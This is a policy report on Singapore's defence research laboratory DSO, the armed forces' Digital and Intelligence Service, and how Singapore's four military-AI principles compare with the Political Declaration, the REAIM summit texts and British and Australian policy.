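# DSO National Laboratories and Singapore's Commitments on Responsible Military AI

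## DSO, the defence ministry and the Digital and Intelligence Service

DSO National Laboratories (DSO) is Singapore's largest defence research and development organisation. Its scientists and engineers work for the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) and the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) in fields including electronic warfare, cryptography, satellites, robotics and artificial intelligence. In 2021 MINDEF announced four principles for military AI, under which it should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. Singapore has since endorsed several international statements, including the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023 and documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The government made these commitments, and what they mean for DSO, a company that works for the government mostly in secret, depends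 on how responsibilities are divided within Singapore's defence establishment.

### From three engineers to a national laboratory

Goh Keng Swee, then defence minister, founded DSO in 1972 with three newly graduated engineers. They worked only on electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming and deceiving an enemy's radar and radio. Goh gave the group a deliberately dull name, the Electronics Testing Centre. Its initials came from the names of the engineers, Er Kwong Wah, Toh Kim Huat and Benny Chan, as Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong told DSO's staff fifty years later in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the DSO50 Jubilee Dinner* (2022).

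Lee had explained the secrecy when he was deputy prime minister, in *Speech by DPM Lee Hsien Loong at the 25th Anniversary Dinner* (1997). He said the SAF could never win by numbers, so it needed a technical edge, which would last only while outsiders knew nothing of it. For years DSO could not tell recruits what their job would be, and engineers could not describe their work to their spouses or publish it after they left. By 1997 staff were publishing papers and speaking at conferences, but limits remained. At the 2022 dinner, Lee had DSO's permission to mention a few projects "briefly and vaguely". He mentioned electronic warfare equipment for the navy's missile gunboats in the 1980s, a television-guided bomb, early work on cryptography, a COVID-19 test and NeuSAR, a radar satellite that DSO had launched that June.

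Lee's 1997 speech also gives a rule of thumb for choosing DSO's projects. A project should promise a large operational benefit, lie within DSO's abilities, and be worth doing in-house, either because Singapore wants to keep it secret or because no supplier will sell the technology. DSO's publications may therefore underrepresent the projects that most need a national laboratory, since these are often the riskiest to publish.

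*DSO remains indispensable to SAF, crucial to fourth service* (Tham, 2022), an article in the armed forces' magazine *Pioneer*, reported that DSO had more than 2,000 employees by July 2022. Three months later Lee gave a figure of over 1,600 scientists and engineers, and DSO National Laboratories' undated profile of itself gives more than 1,700 "research scientists and engineers". The 2,000 seems to include administrative and support staff, which would make the figures compatible.

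DSO began as part of the ministry and became a company in April 1997. Lee said at the time that the change would give it more freedom over personnel, finance and management, because red tape is especially burdensome for researchers. Its primary mission was still to support the SAF. The only available source for its exact legal form is scam.sg's *Business overview*, a third-party copy of company-register data. It lists DSO as a public company limited by guarantee, registered on 19 March 1997. Such a company has no shareholders; its members promise to contribute a fixed sum if it fails. The registration date fits Lee's account, but the legal form is less well sourced than the change of status.

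DSO is a company, but it remains closely tied to the ministry. Its main customer is the SAF, and ministry officials have sat on its board. Cap Vista's *Tan Peng Yam*, a profile on the site of a government investment company, lists MINDEF's Chief Defence Scientist as a board member. An older biography, SMRT's *More about Mr Neo Kian Hong*, lists Neo as DSO's chairman while he was MINDEF's Permanent Secretary for Defence Development, the senior official in charge of research and acquisitions. DSO's autonomy, then, is over how it hires and spends.

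### Who sets policy, who builds and who uses

MINDEF counts DSO as part of its Defence Technology Community. Together with the engineers in the SAF, the community has about 5,000 people, according to MINDEF's *Defence Science and Technology*. Several of its members are offices inside the ministry. The Future Systems and Technology Directorate plans and manages research for MINDEF and the SAF, the Technology Strategy and Policy Office writes technology policy and long-term roadmaps, and other offices handle procurement, the local defence industry and dealings with foreign partners. The ministry and its minister are responsible for policy on military AI.

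The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) is a statutory board (a public body with its own legal basis) under MINDEF. It buys equipment, carries out technology plans and builds defence infrastructure. Its ties to the ministry are at least as close as DSO's. DSTA lists the Permanent Secretary for Defence Development as its chairman and the Chief of Defence Force, the SAF's top officer, as a board member. *RSAF trials AI-enabled tools that speed up mission planning* (Wong, 2026) reports that when the air force tested two planning tools in Australia in October 2026, DSTA developers were working with air force colleagues on an app that cut the time needed to call an air strike by 50 to 80 per cent.

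DSO's job is research and development. DSO National Laboratories' *Our Partners* describes a chain that starts in universities, where DSO sponsors or joins early-stage research, and ends in industry, which takes the results into full-scale development, production and support. MINDEF set up some of the university laboratories. At one of them, founded in 2012 at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, DSO works on robotics and AI, including teams of robots and teams of people and robots.

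The SAF is the user, but MINDEF says it has gone from buying hardware to helping develop it, and describes engineers joining soldiers in the field to learn what operators face. In practice the duties overlap. DSO makes some finished products, such as an encryption chip that Tham says it designed and the SAF already uses. A system developer for the other tool in the October 2026 trials, which drafts helicopter routes, came from the air force's own AI and data unit. A report that "the SAF" or "MINDEF" has adopted an AI system therefore doesn't establish who built it, and DSO's role needs separate evidence.

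### The Digital and Intelligence Service

Before 2022 the SAF's three services were the army, the navy and the air force. Specialists in command, control, communications, computers and intelligence (C4I) supported all three. This C4I community dated from 2012, and in 2017 a Defence Cyber Organisation joined it to lead cybersecurity across the defence sector. On 2 March 2022 MINDEF announced that it would turn the community into a fourth service, the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS). According to MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022) from that day, digital threats were growing in scale and organisation, and a separate service could focus fully on cloud computing, data science and AI.

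The DIS did not yet legally exist. At the end of June MINDEF was still preparing to bring the legislation to Parliament, and Yong (2022), in The Straits Times, reported that an inauguration parade might follow by the end of the year. Defence minister Ng Eng Hen argued for the SAF Bill on 2 August, in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen at Second Reading* (2022). He said that the C4I community had largely been a supporting agency, comparable to logistics or maintenance, but that the digital domain had become a battleground like land, sea and air. He acknowledged that Singapore's intelligence agencies had not yet detected an orchestrated digital campaign against the country, but said it would be prudent not to wait for one.

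Parliament passed the Bill the same day, as Ng (2022) noted when he moved a companion constitutional amendment that lets the President use her own discretion in appointing the new service's chief. The *Singapore Armed Forces and Other Matters Act 2022* (Parliament of Singapore, 2022) adds the digital and intelligence service to the SAF Act of 1972 alongside the older services. President Halimah Yacob inaugurated the DIS at a parade on 28 October 2022 and handed Brigadier-General Lee Yi-Jin his appointment as its first chief, according to MINDEF's *Establishment of the Digital and Intelligence Service* (2022). Only the announcement had come early in the year, although Tham's article of 19 July describes the service as "established early this year".

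The new service's mission is to "defend and dominate in the digital domain", in the words of MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022) for the inauguration. It took over work that the SAF was already doing:

- **Intelligence.** The Joint Intelligence Command supplies MINDEF and the SAF with early warning and operational intelligence. It contains an imagery group and a counter-terrorism group.
- **Communications and cyber defence.** The SAF C4 Command and its Cybersecurity Task Force ran the armed forces' networks and protected them. A separate Cyber Staff coordinated cybersecurity across the defence sector.
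- **Electronic and psychological defence.** The Digital Defence Command works on protecting people and equipment from electronic attack, and on servicemen's psychological resilience.

MINDEF also planned a training command and a Digital Ops-Tech Centre. The centre is the part of the DIS whose work is closest to DSO's. It is meant to give the SAF its own software engineers and AI specialists, who can respond quickly when operational needs change. It partners with the defence technology community, other government agencies, universities and companies. Under the plan in MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022) of 30 June, the centre's digital experts would rotate between the centre, the SAF's operational units and these partners. DSO belongs to the defence technology community, so some of the experts may well spend time there, but MINDEF does not name DSO in this connection or describe any joint project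 between DSO and the centre.

MINDEF was still setting up the centre in February 2023, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2023). The centre's head, Colonel David Kok, said in MINDEF's *The Digital Ops-Tech Centre Enhances In-House Software Engineering for the SAF* (2024) that a small team formed in late 2022 had become an operational centre in 2024. The same source describes the centre's best-known product, Pinpoint, a platform on which more than 300 military and civilian units store, search and share images and videos. AI-powered image search was then still to come. Pinpoint is useful office software that is not closely related to weapons, and much of what a military does with AI likewise raises few of the questions that the international declarations address.

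Tham reports that Ng, visiting an exhibition for DSO's fiftieth anniversary on 19 July 2022, had called DSO indispensable to the SAF and said it would be crucial to the DIS. "Just as DSO enables the Army, Navy, and Air Force, DIS more so", he told journalists, because the new service would centre on cyber, intelligence and information. He expected DSO to help it grow very quickly. The exhibits he had just seen gave his remark some support, since they included image-recognition software that DSO had hardened against deliberate deception. But he was making a forecast at an anniversary celebration, about a service that did not yet exist, and he named no project that DSO would carry out for it.

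### Changes since 2024

AI has since gained a more definite place in the DIS. In a February 2025 speech published by MINDEF (2025), Ng said that applying new technologies, "particularly AI", across the SAF's operations was one of the service's main priorities. Sources differ on when the SAF's AI Centre was established. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2025) and GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* (2025) both give 2024. But on 18 March 2025, two weeks after the fact sheet was issued, Ng said that a new command would "establish" the centre, in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen at the Inauguration* (2025). The centre most probably opened in 2024 and moved into the new command in 2025.

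MINDEF says the centre's tasks are to encourage AI innovation, speed up adoption and build the SAF's own expertise. GovInsider reported that the centre's head, Shawn Kan, named safe, reliable and robust AI as a key focus. Those are three of the four adjectives in MINDEF's principles. Because the centre belongs to the SAF, Kan's statement is evidence of how the armed forces mean to apply the principles, not of DSO's practice.

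The command that Ng inaugurated that day, the SAF C4 and Digitalisation Command, also took in the Digital Ops-Tech Centre and the group that runs the SAF's strategic networks. Cybersecurity went to a new Defence Cyber Command. The training command was the last to be set up. MINDEF had expected to establish it in 2023, and the DIS inaugurated it on 6 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* (2026). It covers cybersecurity, C4, digital skills, electronic protection, information defence and intelligence. One of its schools will work with universities and industry to keep personnel up to date, and more schools are due in 2027. None of the schools AsiaOne lists has AI in its name, though the SAF's digital career tracks have included AI skills since 2022.

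Defence minister Chan Chun Sing, who succeeded Ng in 2025, told Parliament on 27 February 2026 that Singapore's defence capability should have six "arms": the four services, the defence technology community and the defence industries. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, Chan (2026) named DSO and DSTA as the places where years of investment had built up expertise "that money cannot buy". The phrase shows how much the ministry relies on its engineers, but they have no military authority. By contrast, under the 2022 amendments the chief of the DIS sits on the Armed Forces Council and has the legal power to lead the service in a conflict. The helicopter tool in the 2026 trials only suggested routes, and its project lead told Wong that the plan remained subject to human approval.

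DSO cannot make international commitments for Singapore either. States endorse the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents, and the government makes that decision for Singapore. DSO develops and tests technology, so it helps determine how reliable and robust a system is. MINDEF and the SAF decide whether a commander may use that system, against whom and under whose supervision, even when DSO wrote all the software.

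## What Singapore's four principles for military AI require

Singapore's four principles first appeared in one sentence of a speech, *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2021). Ng told a defence technology summit on 12 October 2021 that the defence establishment had set "preliminary AI guiding principles" that year: responsible, safe, reliable and robust. He did not define any of the four words. Earlier in the speech, he asked whether militaries could tolerate mistakes that are extremely rare but kill innocent people or have irreversible consequences, and he did not answer the question.

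By May 2024 the government had published definitions of the principles in a submission on autonomous weapons, which the United Nations printed in a report alongside the views of other states. The government repeated them almost word for word in a 2025 submission on military AI in general, *Singapore's National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*. An undated Ministry of Foreign Affairs page, *Disarmament*, carries the same text. The government has since dropped the word "preliminary" from its description of the principles, and in a February 2025 speech on MINDEF's website, Ng called them "a set of guiding principles".

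According to both submissions, the government developed the principles in consultation with defence technologists, military planners, international law experts and policy professionals. The 2024 text adds that this took "several years". Neither text names DSO. DSO employs many of the country's defence technologists, so some of them were probably consulted, but there is no public evidence of this.

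### The four principles

**Responsible.** This principle addresses emergent behaviour, which is behaviour a system's makers did not intend or foresee. According to the 2024 submission, such behaviour in an autonomous weapon could lead to unintended escalation, friendly fire or unlawful harm to civilians. Every AI system must therefore have a well-defined intended use, and its developers and users are both responsible for the outcomes.

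If engineers train a model to find ships in surveillance images and a commander later uses it to choose targets, the commander has gone beyond the intended use and cannot blame the software. The engineers may also be at fault if they never made the model's limits clear. The principle requires work from both the SAF, which knows the task, and the developers, who know the system. But it doesn't divide responsibility between them or specify whether responsibility means discipline, legal liability or only a duty to explain. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares Singapore's principles with those of the United States, the United Kingdom, NATO and several international processes, and finds that none of the documents defines accountability or responsibility.

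The principle that military AI should be **reliable** addresses the risk of error. Developers should minimise unintended bias and make a system's output consistent. Systems must also be tested and assured "to a level appropriate for their intended use". Assurance means gathering evidence that a system performs as required. It makes sense for the standard to depend on the use, since a targeting error may kill someone, whereas a wrong photo search result wastes a minute. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model can make the same error every time, such as mistaking fishing boats for warships.

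Ng's question about rare mistakes shows how demanding this principle could be. If a system completes *n* independent, realistic trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses, they would need about 300,000 such trials. Few military systems could be tested realistically that many times, so testers would have to rely partly on simulation, or the SAF would have to restrict how it uses the system. The people who decide what level of testing is "appropriate" therefore have a great deal of power.

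**Robust.** This principle requires developers to design systems from the start to withstand malicious actors, who may break into a system or feed it inputs designed to fool it. DSO has published research on such inputs. Developers must also document the development process well enough to support explanations, to address the "black box effect", the difficulty of seeing how an AI model reaches its output.

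A developer could fully meet the documentation requirement with a model whose individual decisions nobody can explain. Good records would help an investigator find out which data the model was trained on and which tests it passed, but an operator could not learn from them why the model had just labelled a particular vehicle as hostile.

**Safe.** The last principle covers AI failure where safety is critical. A system must be safe for the platform that carries it and for "the surrounding assets and personnel". A drone, for instance, should not crash or hit the ground crew. Meeting this requirement would involve the engineers who build the AI into a vehicle or aircraft and the SAF units that operate it. In one respect the principle goes further than the law of armed conflict, which, as Liivoja points out, has no rule against friendly fire. The definition doesn't mention civilians, but the government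 says elsewhere in the 2025 submission that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how wars are fought.

### What the wording leaves open

The principles contain no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum number of tests. This omission is the easiest to defend, because no single figure could suit both a maintenance scheduler and a missile. Liivoja doubts that anyone can write a detailed rule on human involvement that holds for all AI systems, and a detailed rule on testing would face the same difficulty.

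The failure to name an approving authority is harder to defend, because the government could say who decides that a system has passed, whatever the system is. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer, the buyer, the commander or an independent body judges the evidence. This matters for DSO, which would be judging its own work if it both built and certified a system.

Singapore's principles do not include a rule on human control of weapons. They make people responsible for outcomes, but a person can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. The British principles, by contrast, call for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. The American and NATO lists include a principle of "governability", which covers the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. Singapore has no separate principle for this,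 although its first principle addresses the same danger.

Liivoja's overall judgment is more positive. He thinks Singapore's principles focus more narrowly and clearly on managing risk than the others do, and he calls its decision to treat robustness and safety as separate principles "quite instructive". This is fair, because each principle starts from a specific thing that could go wrong, which gives engineers somewhere to begin. The principles are less helpful to commanders who want to know what they may leave to a machine.

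### Official statements on human control

Ministers and officials have said more about people and machines in speeches. At an international summit in Seoul on 10 September 2024, Ng (2024), in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, summed up the principles as accountability, appropriate testing, design against attack, and the risk of failure. He did not mention human control. At a lunch the same day, in further *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2024), he said the summit's Blueprint for Action would help ensure "appropriate human decision making at crisis points". He did not define "appropriate" or "crisis points".

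Most later statements have been about accountability. In Seoul a year later, Zaqy (2025), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad*, said that "autonomous does not mean unaccountable" and that people must own the consequences of using AI. Joseph Leong, the ministry's top civil servant, spoke on 20 July 2026 at the official dinner of the Digital Defence Symposium, which drew participants from 35 countries, according to MINDEF's *Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Building Digital and Information Resilience* (2026). Leong (2026), in *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, said that AI agents in a military setting could carry out highly consequential actions, "including lethal tasks", and asked how defence organisations should design for accountability as they automate more. He said that "machines cannot carry responsibility — people and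 institutions must", and that senior officials and commanders could not leave the problem to IT teams.

Defence minister Chan Chun Sing has come closest to a statement on control itself. At a public dialogue on 24 June 2026, he said that AI could speed up making sense of information, identifying targets and choosing weapons for them, but that people must remain part of every military operation. He also warned against handing responsibility to an algorithm that nobody understands. This account comes from a report two days later in the Tamil-language newspaper Tamil Murasu, not from a ministry transcript, so the gist is more reliable than the exact wording. Being "part of" an operation could mean approving each strike, monitoring the system and being able to stop it, or only setting its mission beforehand. In the newspaper's account, Chan did not specify which he meant.

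Three weeks earlier, Chan had told the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, that "no government wants an uncontrollable AI-enabled weapons system". He also described a "Regulation Paradox", in which regulating too early stifles innovation, but regulating too late means contending with entrenched norms. The paradox may help explain why Singapore has not published a firmer rule, though Chan did not apply it to his own ministry.

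Singapore's formal position is that states should prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and place limits on the others. Liivoja explains that this law does not directly address how far people must intervene in operating a weapon, so Singapore's position doesn't settle how much control a person must have. Other governments have been more explicit. In the same United Nations report, the Philippines writes that people must always keep "meaningful control over the use of force", which includes the ability to abort an operation and to limit its area and duration.

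### British and Australian policy

The UK and Australia have published more than Singapore has about how they turn principles into duties. The main British policy is the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. In a passage Liivoja quotes, it requires staff to identify everyone an AI system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess its impact on each group. This is much broader than Singapore's reference to surrounding personnel.

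In response to the directive, each part of the UK Ministry of Defence nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers must make sure that their organisations have the processes, policies and means of escalation to show that they have addressed each ethical principle. The ministry calls this the start of a journey. The appointments give Parliament and the public someone to question, though they don't prove that the officers can stop a bad project.

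The British rule on weapons is loose. It requires "context appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". In *Autonomous Weapons*, Goldie (2022) gave the government's answer to a September 2022 parliamentary question about how the ministry planned to elaborate on that phrase to give officers practical guidance.

Australia's published policy is more specific about individuals. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) makes an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, answerable for an AI capability at each stage of its life. The department must document the transfer of accountability when the capability moves from one stage to the next, for example from acquisition into service. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must record and accept the system's risks and limitations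 and communicate them to the successor. In the ship-finding example, the records would name the official who was accountable when the model's use changed.

Accountable Officers must also ensure each system has a suitable "control model", a description of how people control it during operation. The options range from direct human oversight to machines teaming with other machines, so Australia has not promised that a person will approve every action. For weapons, staff must seek early legal advice on whether the system needs a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges Australia to check that new weapons are lawful. The department also lists the outside bodies that oversee it, including parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General.

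Australia's settings contain no numerical thresholds either. They differ from Singapore's principles mainly in assigning decisions to people and requiring documentation. The department says the settings are how it implements the Political Declaration and the first two REAIM documents, all of which Singapore has also endorsed.

### Is there a Singaporean equivalent?

No comparable Singaporean policy has been found in public sources, but one may exist, and there are signs that the defence establishment has been working on one. In the 2025 submission, the government says that its sectors, including defence, "are developing frameworks for AI governance", and that the four principles have "informed" how it develops, tests and deploys military AI. GovInsider reported that Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat said in March 2025 that DSTA was working with industry and researchers on verification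 and validation frameworks for AI-enabled autonomous systems. Verification checks that engineers have built a system to its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Both would put the "reliable" principle into practice.

The most specific evidence of the Singapore Armed Forces' (SAF) work on AI governance is an undated job advertisement on a recruitment site. AI Singapore, a national research and talent programme, was seeking a manager to work with the SAF AI Centre on an AI governance framework and a "playbook" for applying it. The duties include measuring how well the governance works, and applicants should be able to assess controls that keep a person involved. If the advertisement is accurate, the armed forces were still building their framework when it appeared. The advertisement does not mention weapons or the four principles, and it does not give DSO a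 role.

Chan told Parliament in February 2026 that the SAF, like other professional armed forces, "does not disclose every capability we develop or deploy", and that it announces acquisitions when disclosure is "operationally useful". He linked investment ahead of future threats to keeping a "decisive edge", much as Lee had defended DSO's secrecy in 1997. These are good reasons to hide what a system can do. They also justify hiding some test standards, since an enemy who knew the acceptable error rate would know how often to expect a mistake. They are weaker reasons for withholding the name of the office that approves a system, or the rule on when a person must authorise an attack. Britain and Australia have published at least part of that information without revealing how their weapons perform.

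## Singapore's international commitments on military AI

Singapore has endorsed four international texts on military AI: the US-led Political Declaration and the outcome documents of the three REAIM summits, which are the Call to Action (2023), the Blueprint for Action (2024) and the Pathways to Action (2026). None is legally binding. The US State Department called the Declaration "a series of non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. Two Reuters reports, Joyce Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military* (2024) and Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), describe the summit documents similarly. But the four texts cover testing, records and oversight in more detail than Singapore's own four principles do, and several of their provisions concern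 work that only a developer can do.

### The first two summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM because earlier talks had dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons, while most military AI has other uses. The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023. Ng later said that 57 countries had endorsed its Call to Action, including the United States and China, and the Government of Singapore lists the text among its endorsements. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, writes in RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the Call to Action was very broad and mostly encouraged further dialogue.

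In February 2024 MINDEF hosted consultations for Asia with the two founding countries. Representatives of 15 countries attended, including China, India and members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Organisers held similar workshops in Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online one for Europe and North America. Harjani thinks the most important feature of these meetings was that they gave smaller and poorer countries a chance to speak.

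Singapore co-hosted the Seoul summit in September 2024 with South Korea, the Netherlands, Kenya and the United Kingdom. MINDEF's *Dr Ng: Singapore Endorses REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024) reported on 10 September that more than 60 countries had endorsed the Blueprint for Action. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. Ng said Singapore endorsed the Blueprint because "it is aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint". By his account, Singapore's policy came before the Blueprint, so it is hard to credit the Blueprint with anything that MINDEF or DSO has done since.

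Harjani picks out three points in the Blueprint. The first is that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Singapore gives up nothing by agreeing to this, since it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone. The second is that states should develop legal reviews of military AI. Harjani notes that few countries have the capacity to review new weapons, and that AI is harder to review than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology. For example, a model that labels vehicles in drone footage might never be part of a weapon, or an armed force might connect it to one a year after its last legal review. The third is data governance. He sees no incentive for countries to let outsiders examine military data sets.

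### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration at the Hague summit in February 2023, and other states endorsed it that autumn. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had done so, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The total reached 45 on 13 November, and both Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* (2023) and a U.S. State Department statement (2023) name Singapore among them. Singapore may already have been one of the 32 states announced on 1 November.

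The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making recommendations. It therefore covers weapons as well as software for searching photographs. It contains ten measures, which the endorsing states say they "will" implement.

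Some of the measures apply mainly to ministries and commanders. States should take steps, "such as legal reviews", to ensure they use military AI lawfully. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications, including weapons. People who use an AI system or approve its use need enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

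Other measures concern how engineers design and test systems. Every system should be designed for an explicit, well-defined use. Testing and assurance should be "appropriate and rigorous" and continue throughout the system's life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, states should check that updates have not weakened its critical safety features. Continued testing goes beyond Singapore's "reliable" principle, which sets no timing for testing. A retrained model may fail tests it passed earlier, so certifying it only at delivery would not be enough.

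The tenth measure calls for safeguards against failure, including the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" it. Singapore accepted this requirement by endorsing the Declaration, but its own principles contain no separate requirement of this kind. The measure sensibly gives switching off only as an example, since cutting the power to a drone above a crowd could be worse than letting it land.

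The Declaration lets states keep much of their work secret. It says that data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent to, and auditable by, "relevant defense personnel". DSO could meet this standard without publishing anything, provided that authorised auditors in the defence establishment could inspect its work. The endorsing states also promise to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures. Singapore has made its commitment public, but it has published only its principles and little about the procedures behind them, whereas Australia has published a policy that it says implements the Declaration. Since each state judges what is "appropriate", nobody can show that Singapore has broken its promise.

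The number of endorsing states rose from 47 on 22 November 2023, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), to 54 by March 2024. That month the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at a first plenary meeting, where the endorsing states planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, as the law and policy journal Just Security reports. The text has no expiry date, and Singapore can apply all ten measures without American help, but it has lost the meetings where states could compare how they were applying them.

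### The Pathways to Action

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. It had been postponed from September 2025, according to the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Waldersee reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the Pathways to Action on 5 February. By 26 February the number was 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by Harjani and Mei Ching Liu. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) gives 39, which is probably a slightly older count. The longest list, with 45 countries, is in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated page by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that was online by July 2026.

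Singapore is on the Spanish list, but it isn't clear whether it signed at the summit or in the months that followed. Waldersee named seven "major signatories" on the day, not including Singapore, and did not name the other 28. A late signature would suggest that Singapore, a co-host of the previous summit in Seoul, had hesitated. All five Seoul co-hosts eventually signed. The Philippines is the only other Southeast Asian country on the list. Brunei, which had endorsed the Blueprint, is not on it.

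The Pathways document is the most practical of the three. It builds on *Responsible by Design*, a September 2025 report by the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Netherlands set up after the first summit. The report's front matter lists Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF) beside Dutch, Spanish and South Korean ministries, which suggests that MINDEF supported the commission in some way.

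Only states endorse REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), but its recommendations are an invitation to "all stakeholders", including industry and academia, so a laboratory such as DSO can treat them as addressed to itself. Paragraph 9 calls for a "responsible by design" approach, which means applying the principles from the earliest planning until the system goes out of service. A team that consulted lawyers and safety specialists only after finishing its software would not be following this approach.

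Paragraph 11 lists reliability, security, unintended bias and explainability as problems that better assurance can address, and warns of adversaries who manipulate data, models or outputs. It also acknowledges that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them, and mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. However, it does not recommend that armed forces hold back a system they cannot yet assure. A later paragraph supports research on robustness and interpretability (understanding how a model works internally), which is the recommendation a research laboratory could act on most directly.

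Under paragraph 15 of the Pathways text, states should build testing into their policies, doctrines and procurement. Where appropriate, they should certify systems against requirements proportionate to the benefits and risks, and link each system to the uses it has been tested for. For example, a model certified for finding ships would need new tests before it could be used to choose targets. Singapore's requirement of a "well-defined intended use" implies much the same, but the Pathways text links the use to evidence from testing.

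Under paragraph 12, tools that help people decide should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It makes the right degree of human involvement depend on the operation, the system's function and technical limits, and the training and fatigue of the people involved. Including fatigue is useful because an officer who has approved machine recommendations for eighteen hours may still be formally "involved" while hardly reading them. Developers can help, for instance by designing an interface that shows how uncertain a recommendation is. But the paragraph sets no minimum level of involvement, so Singapore remains as free as before to decide when a person must approve an attack.

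Paragraph 18 recommends audit trails and documentation throughout a system's life, with mechanisms for reporting incidents. Under Singapore's "robust" principle, there should be good records of how developers built a system. An audit trail can also record what the system did in use, which would help an investigator if, for example, it had labelled a bus as a military truck. Developers have to design this logging into the system, since a model's inputs and outputs are often hard to reconstruct afterwards.

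Paragraph 21 encourages states to name a national focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, within the relevant departments. Britain has appointed officers of roughly this kind, but Singapore has no publicly identified equivalent. A focal point would coordinate policy and deal with foreign counterparts but would not necessarily approve systems, so appointing one would not settle who judges DSO's test results.

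### ASEAN, the United Nations and the United States

In February 2025, ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in Penang, Malaysia. According to the Government of Singapore, they committed to promoting accountable and responsible use, and aimed to exchange information and share best practices. The statement is vaguer than any of the four texts above, but it has the advantage of including every ASEAN member. A month earlier, Harjani had counted only three ASEAN countries among the Blueprint's endorsers.

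The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. Singapore said in 2025 that it would be "favourably disposed" to an open-ended working group on the subject, which any member state could join. It wanted the group to hear from technologists and military planners as well as lawyers and policy specialists. The 2025 resolution instead provided for a smaller, three-day informal exchange in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. Harjani and Liu hoped that states would use it to recover some of the momentum they had lost.

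Singapore treats autonomous weapons separately. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons the most appropriate forum because it brings together legal, military and technological experts. The ministry hopes that states will agree on the elements of an instrument to govern these weapons. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (2026), American researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn complain that the group moves at a "glacial pace" while armed forces are already using the technology.

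The United States has become an obstacle to the UN work. It and Russia opposed the 2025 resolutions (Arms Control Today, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). But in December 2025 it joined Singapore and five other countries in signing the Pax Silica Declaration, a non-binding agreement on AI, technology supply chains and infrastructure (Ng Wei Kai, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). The declaration concerns access to technology and does not replace the discussions on military conduct that ended in 2025.

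### Can REAIM work without the great powers?

RSIS has published two main criticisms of REAIM. In January 2025, Harjani argued that the Blueprint offered no guidance on implementation, had no institution to support it, and could not improve the governance of military AI unless countries committed resources. He suggested working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts, and more money for the Global Commission. He thought Singapore was well placed to lead in Southeast Asia, but expected difficulties because ASEAN countries differ widely in wealth and military capability. He also expected their habit of not interfering in one another's affairs to complicate work on issues such as legal reviews.

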